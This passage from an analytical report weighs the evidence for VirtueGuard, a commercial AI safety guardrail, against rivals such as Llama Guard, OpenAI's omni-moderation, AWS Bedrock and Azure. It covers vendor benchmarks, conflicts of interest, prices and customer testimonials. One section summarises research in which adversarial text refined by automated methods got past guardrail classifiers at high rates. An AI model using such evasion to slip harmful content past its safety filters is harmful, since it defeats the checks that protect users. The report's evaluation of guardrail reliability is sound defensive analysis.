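NeuralTrust's results also show how much a rival's score depends on its settings. Bedrock's F1 on jailbreaks fell from 0.851 to 0.619 when only high-confidence flags counted. Azure's F1 on toxic language ranged from 0.070 to 0.913. A vendor could make either product look good or bad on the same test items by changing its settings, so Together AI leaves a serious gap when it doesn't report the settings.

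NeuralTrust acknowledges that building the test around its own categories gave it an advantage. It also publishes its test size, settings and weakest results, while Together AI publishes none of these for VirtueGuard.

### Who had an interest in the figures

Together AI was selling VirtueGuard when it published the comparison, and it competes with AWS and Azure in renting out AI models. Together AI's chief executive, Vipul Ved Prakash, also praises Virtue AI in a testimonial on the copy of the home page.

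Together AI co-founder Chris Ré was also an investor in Virtue AI. Virtue AI's funding announcement of April 2025 lists him among its existing investors, and Enterprise Security Tech's *Virtue AI Secures $30M to Reinvent Generative AI Security* identifies him as Stanford's Chris Ré. Together AI's launch post, published three months later, doesn't mention the investment. There is no sign that Ré had any part in the comparison, which favored Virtue AI, but Together AI should have told readers that one of its founders owned part of the company.

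Such problems are common in the field. In *BELLS-O*, a 2026 benchmark of guardrails, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia complain that existing benchmarks are often biased towards vendors and leave out cost and latency. Other vendors' comparisons also favour their own products. Fiddler's *2025 Benchmarks Report* ranks the company's own guardrails first for speed and accuracy, and Dynamo AI's *DynamoGuard 10x faster and more performant content moderation* advertises latency a tenth that of other products.

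### How the rivals differ in features and price

Neither Virtue AI nor Together AI appears to have published a comparison of VirtueGuard with Llama Guard or OpenAI's omni-moderation, though both rivals are cheap and easy to try. Together AI hosted Llama Guard 4 itself until August 2026, so it could easily have compared the two.

Features are easier to compare than accuracy. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes Llama Guard 4 as a 12-billion-parameter model that takes text and images. LM Market Cap, a site that tracks model prices, lists hosted access to it at $0.18 per million tokens. The details for omni-moderation come from OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*. The AWS price is the list price for Bedrock's content filters since a cut in December 2024.

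| Guardrail | Open weights? | Inputs | Price | Custom policies? |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| VirtueGuard | No | Text; separate models for images, audio, video and code | Not public | Yes, through PolicyGuard |
| Llama Guard 4 | Yes | Text and images | Free to download; $0.18 per million tokens hosted | Built-in categories, but customers can retrain it |
| omni-moderation | No | Text and images | Free | No, but customers can set their own thresholds |
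| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | No | Text and images | $0.15 per 1,000 text units for content filters | Yes, as banned topics described in plain language |
| Azure AI Content Safety | No | Text and images | Charged by volume | Yes, as custom categories |

AWS's content filters would cost $150 for a million short messages of one text unit each. Llama Guard 4 would cost about $90 for the same number if each check used 500 tokens, including the guardrail's own instructions. Running a small classifier on rented hardware can be far cheaper. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* estimates about $4 per million checks for PromptGuard-86M, an open model that detects attacks on prompts. VirtueGuard's hardware costs could be similarly low if the model is small, but customers would also pay a licence fee.

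OpenAI's free model has 13 categories, but none for privacy or specialised advice, both of which VirtueGuard covers. Only six work on images, and sexual content involving minors is not one of them. OpenAI warns that it keeps upgrading the model, so customers who set their own thresholds may have to recalibrate them.

On paper, VirtueGuard's clearest advantage over the other four is the range of media it covers. A company that needs to screen voice messages can't use omni-moderation, which doesn't accept audio. But Together AI's launch post doesn't report any speed or accuracy results for audio.

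## What do published tests show?

No academic group, customer or outside evaluator appears to have published a test of VirtueGuard. Several benchmarks cover the rivals that Together AI compared with VirtueGuard, and their results suggest how much a guardrail's score depends on the test.

### Searching for VirtueGuard by name

A search for VirtueGuard mostly turns up product directories. CyberSecTools' *VirtueGuard vs Verax Protect* recommends VirtueGuard to teams that run many AI agents, based on features, company size and deployment options. It also repeats Virtue AI's advertised response time of under 10 milliseconds. There are no user reviews yet. FeaturedCustomers, a directory of testimonials, gives Virtue AI 4.8 out of 5 from 283 "reference ratings", but has only seven testimonials and no case studies.

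Academic tests tend to use models that anyone can download. *PGuard* (2026) compares a new guardrail with eight separate guardrail models, including Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tests ten publicly available models from six organisations. Neither paper includes VirtueGuard.

Researchers can test closed products too, with access. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which covers Southeast Asian languages and cultures, includes commercial services from Microsoft Azure, Google, OpenAI and Lakera. VirtueGuard would have been about as easy to test as these while Together AI offered it on its shared service. *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, from the consultancy Wavestone, names seven of the nine products it covers, and VirtueGuard is not one of the seven.

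### GuardSet-X, a benchmark with ties to Virtue AI

VirtueGuard is missing even from a benchmark that Virtue AI helped to fund. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrails in June 2025, when VirtueGuard was already on sale. The benchmark is also called GuardSet-X and is separate from Virtue AI's PolicyGuard. Virtue AI's chief executive, Bo Li, is one of the lead authors, and Li and a co-author both list the company as an affiliation. The version presented at the NeurIPS conference, *PolyGuard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), also covers 19 guardrails.

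The researchers may have left VirtueGuard out to avoid promoting a product that one of them sells, which would be reasonable. The omission isn't evidence that VirtueGuard would have done badly. But Virtue AI has the model, and the test its chief executive helped design is public, so the company could publish a score at any time.

Kang and colleagues built the benchmark in four steps:

1. An AI agent collected more than 150 policies from eight domains: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation.
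2. A language model turned the policies into more than 1,000 rules, grouped into over 400 risk categories.
3. Models with weak safety training wrote messages that broke each rule, some blatantly and some subtly. A model then made small edits to each message to give it a harmless purpose.
4. The researchers presented the messages in several formats, including questions, instructions and conversations, and added misleading text to some of the unsafe ones to simulate attacks.

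The resulting set has more than 100,000 items, about half of them unsafe. In an invented example, "Tell my client how to split deposits so the bank won't report them" might become "Tell my staff how to spot clients who split deposits so the bank won't report them". A guardrail that only looks for suspicious words will get one of these wrong.

The labels depend on whether the models followed their instructions. A message meant to break a rule subtly may not break it at all. Real users may also phrase things differently from a language model.

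The results cover 12 columns, because some domains have more than one. These are the lowest and highest F1 scores, out of 100, for five of the guardrails:

| Guardrail | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 63.8 (code) | 90.4 (finance) |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 5.3 (EU AI Act) | 83.5 (cybersecurity) |
| AWS Bedrock | 28.3 (EU AI Act) | 80.2 (cybersecurity) |
| omni-moderation (OpenAI) | 0.3 (code) | 59.1 (cybersecurity) |
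| Azure AI Content Safety | 0.0 (finance) | 20.7 (streaming services) |

On a test that is half unsafe, a guardrail that flagged every item would score 67. Llama Guard 4 and Bedrock beat that only in cybersecurity. They are still more useful than a guardrail that blocks everything, so it helps to look at recall and false alarms separately. Most of the 19 guardrails missed many unsafe items. On social media, their precision averaged 0.701 but their recall averaged 0.479, so on average they let through more than half of the unsafe items.

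Kang and colleagues also conclude that smaller guardrails sometimes beat larger ones, which would be a good sign for VirtueGuard-Text-Lite if it is as small as its name and speed suggest. One of their two examples is weak. The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 had a higher average F1 than the 8-billion version (0.485 against 0.423), but its scores in every column are close to what random guessing would produce. The other example is stronger, because the 3-billion-parameter Granite Guardian averaged 0.774 against 0.749 for the 5-billion version, and both were far better than chance.

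### Why AWS and Azure swap places

Bedrock beat Azure in all 12 columns of GuardSet-X. Together AI reported the opposite order, with Azure at 81% and Bedrock at 76%. Both results could be correct, because the tests probably differ in content and settings.

Azure's scores vary widely with the type of content. On GuardSet-X's Instagram items, Azure scored 53 for sexual solicitation, 1 for fraud and scams, and 0 for intellectual property. Bedrock scored 56, 38 and 18 in the same categories. Azure scored higher than Bedrock on extremism (43 against 24) and graphic violence (42 against 30). Which of the two does better on a test therefore depends on the test's mix of categories.

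Test scores also depend on settings. Azure returns a severity level instead of a yes or no, so someone has to decide which levels count as unsafe. Kang and colleagues kept every product's default configuration, which fairly shows what a customer gets without adjustment but may understate what the product can detect. NeuralTrust's test, described earlier, showed how much Azure's score can change with its settings.

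OpenAI's omni-moderation scored no higher than 59.1 in any column of GuardSet-X. In TrueFoundry's *Benchmarking LLM Guardrail Providers*, OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.899, or about 90 on the same scale, on 400 samples that TrueFoundry put together. That is slightly higher than the 89% that Together AI reports for VirtueGuard, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's free service is the better guardrail.

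GuardSet-X also helps with a puzzle from the earlier comparison, where Bedrock wrongly flagged 23.5% of safe items in Together AI's test and almost none in NeuralTrust's. On a half-unsafe test, the false positive rate follows from the recall *r* and the F1 score:

*f* = *r* × (2 − F1) / F1 − 1

For finance, Bedrock's recall of 0.530 and F1 of 0.641 give a false alarm rate of about 12% by this method. The rate is between roughly 11% and 32% in 11 of the 12 columns, and an implausible 64% in the EU AI Act column. These are estimates, since the published scores are averages over several policies, but they suggest that Bedrock raises many false alarms when safe items closely resemble unsafe ones. Together AI's figure for Bedrock is believable if its test had similar items, though a customer whose users mostly ask about parcels or passwords should expect far fewer false alarms.

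### What happens under attack

Kang and colleagues also tested how well guardrails withstand attacks. They took unsafe messages that five of the strongest guardrails had all caught, added text meant to mislead the guardrail, and refined that text with automated methods. The altered messages got past WildGuard, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, about 20% of the time on average. They got past the 5-billion-parameter Granite Guardian, which had been among the best on unaltered messages, 93% of the time. The other three guardrails missed roughly 65% to 78% of them. A high F1 on ordinary messages is therefore a poor predictor of how well a guardrail resists attacks.

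Guardrails may also do worse on new attacks. Young tested ten models on prompts from public benchmarks and on newly written ones, and all ten did substantially worse on the new ones. The best model overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, had an accuracy of 85.3% on the full set of 1,445 prompts, but that figure combines both kinds of prompt and so doesn't show the difference. Public benchmark prompts, or close copies, may have been in the models' training data. This is another reason it matters which test VirtueGuard's 89% came from.

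ServiceNow credits VirtueGuard-Text-Lite's "multiple normalization layers" with keeping it stable under adversarial inputs. These layers keep the numbers inside a network within a steady range. Nearly every transformer has them, including the ones that these attacks fooled, so having them doesn't replace testing the model against attacks.

### The Artificial Analysis comparison

Artificial Analysis partnered with NVIDIA on its 2026 comparison, which included several NVIDIA models, but says it did the analysis independently. It also tested guardrails from Meta, Google, IBM, OpenAI, Qwen and the Allen Institute. It did not test VirtueGuard, Bedrock or Azure, so the comparison can't be used to check Together AI's claims about any of them.

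Each model classified the same 7,232 prompts from three public datasets:

| Dataset | Prompts | What it contains |
| :- | :- | :- |
| WildGuardTest | 1,699 | Harmful and harmless prompts, partly written by AI |
| ToxicChat | 5,083 | Real messages to a public chatbot, about 7% of them toxic |
| XSTest | 450 | 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones |

The headline score is the unweighted average of the F1 scores on the three datasets. This stops ToxicChat from dominating, but makes each XSTest prompt count about 11 times as much as a ToxicChat prompt. A model that is bad at telling "kill a process" from a threat will drop several places, even if its users rarely write such phrases.

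Omni-moderation's latency can't be compared directly with the other models', because only its timing includes a network trip. Artificial Analysis otherwise set up the test carefully. It discloses every prompt it used and followed each developer's instructions. For models that need the operator to supply a policy, it wrote one broad policy per format and used it for all three datasets. Google's ShieldGemma therefore had to cover more than the four categories it advertises, which may have lowered its score.

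The scores appear in interactive charts and cover only text prompts. Artificial Analysis did not test how well guardrails check the main model's responses, although many customers buy them for that purpose. It also left out images, audio, long conversations and agents' tool calls, most of which it lists as priorities for future tests. If VirtueGuard had taken part, its scores would have covered only text prompts, not the images, audio, video and code that the family also handles.

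### Newer scores for open rivals

The French company Mistral gives more detailed scores in the model card for Shieldstral, its 3-billion-parameter open guardrail. FriendliAI, which hosts AI models, carries a copy. These are F1 scores from Mistral's own 2026 tests:

| Test | Shieldstral 3B | GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | Qwen3Guard 8B | Nemotron 3.5 4B | Llama Guard 4 12B |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
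| WildGuardTest, prompts | 88.1 | 87.3 | 88.2 | 84.4 | 74.3 |
| ToxicChat, prompts | 84.1 | 79.8 | 75.6 | 72.2 | 51.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation, prompts | 81.4 | 84.0 | 74.7 | 74.7 | 73.9 |
| BeaverTails, responses | 85.0 | 83.8 | 85.9 | 83.3 | 69.8 |
| XSTest, responses | 93.5 | 93.8 | 92.9 | 86.9 | 89.0 |

Mistral has a stake in these results, and it chose the settings. For example, it let GPT-OSS-Safeguard reason at length but switched off reasoning for NVIDIA's Nemotron. However, Mistral names the tests, explains the settings and reports several results where a rival wins, and anyone can download the models to check its findings.

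VirtueGuard's 89% isn't comparable with the scores in this table, though it would look strong in most rows. ToxicChat, where only 7% of messages are toxic, shows why. Suppose VirtueGuard kept the false positive rate that Together AI reports (0.058) and caught 85% of toxic messages, as estimated earlier for a test in which half the messages are unsafe. About half of its flags would be wrong, and its F1 would be around 65, lower than every model in the table except Llama Guard 4. VirtueGuard might well raise fewer false alarms on ordinary chat and score much higher, but confirming that would require running it on ToxicChat.

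Mistral's figures don't establish how good the open models are either. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, a 2026 workshop paper, tests 14 of them on 79,331 samples and reports that the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard and GPT-OSS-Safeguard miss up to 75% of unsafe content. One possible reason is that the paper counts profanity as unsafe, while many guardrail policies don't forbid it. Profanity isn't on VirtueGuard's published list of categories, so VirtueGuard could also score badly on this test even if it does what its customers bought it for.

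The open models also have published image results, while VirtueGuard's ImageGuard has none. Mistral reports an F1 of 81.8 for Shieldstral and 30.8 for Llama Guard 4 on UnsafeBench, an image test.

### What customers' statements are worth

Virtue AI's funding announcement of April 2025 included statements from two customers, Uber and Glean. Kai Wang, a product manager at Uber, said that Uber was working with Virtue AI to add "robust content safety guardrails" to Uber's generative AI products. This is decent evidence that Uber was using VirtueGuard or preparing to use it. The statement does not include an error rate, a comparison with another product or the amount of traffic the guardrails handled.

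The statement from Glean, which makes workplace search and AI tools, is weaker. Its chief executive, Arvind Jain, said that working with Virtue AI helped Glean stay ahead of threats, but he did not mention guardrails. He also said that companies have different security needs and that Glean believes in letting them choose their approach. Virtue AI's home page leaves out this second remark, which makes the statement read as though Virtue AI may have been one option for Glean's customers when it is included. Glean and Virtue AI also share an investor, Lightspeed, which co-led Virtue AI's funding and lists Glean among the companies it has backed.

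Glean has since developed its own detection models. *AI is its own best safeguard* says that ready-made models did not fully protect businesses, and reports that Glean's models were 97.8% accurate on prompt injection and 93.5% on toxic content. It compares them with an open-source model and two large cloud providers, all unnamed, and doesn't mention Virtue AI. Glean may still use Virtue AI's products for something else, such as red-teaming, but its name on a customer list is poor evidence that it considers VirtueGuard the most accurate option.

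Even a satisfied customer may not know how accurate a guardrail is, because users complain about false alarms but hardly anyone reports a harmful message that the guardrail missed. Companies also buy software for its price, speed or compatibility with their existing systems, and ServiceNow may use VirtueGuard for any of these reasons.

Misses are also hard to find with spot checks. If 1% of messages are unsafe and VirtueGuard catches 85% of them, about one in 620 of the messages it passes will be unsafe. If it catches only half, about one in 190 will be. An employee who read 100 passed messages would probably find nothing wrong in either case. To tell these catch rates apart, a customer would need people to label thousands of passed messages as well as a sample of the flagged ones. None of VirtueGuard's named customers appears to have published results from such a check.
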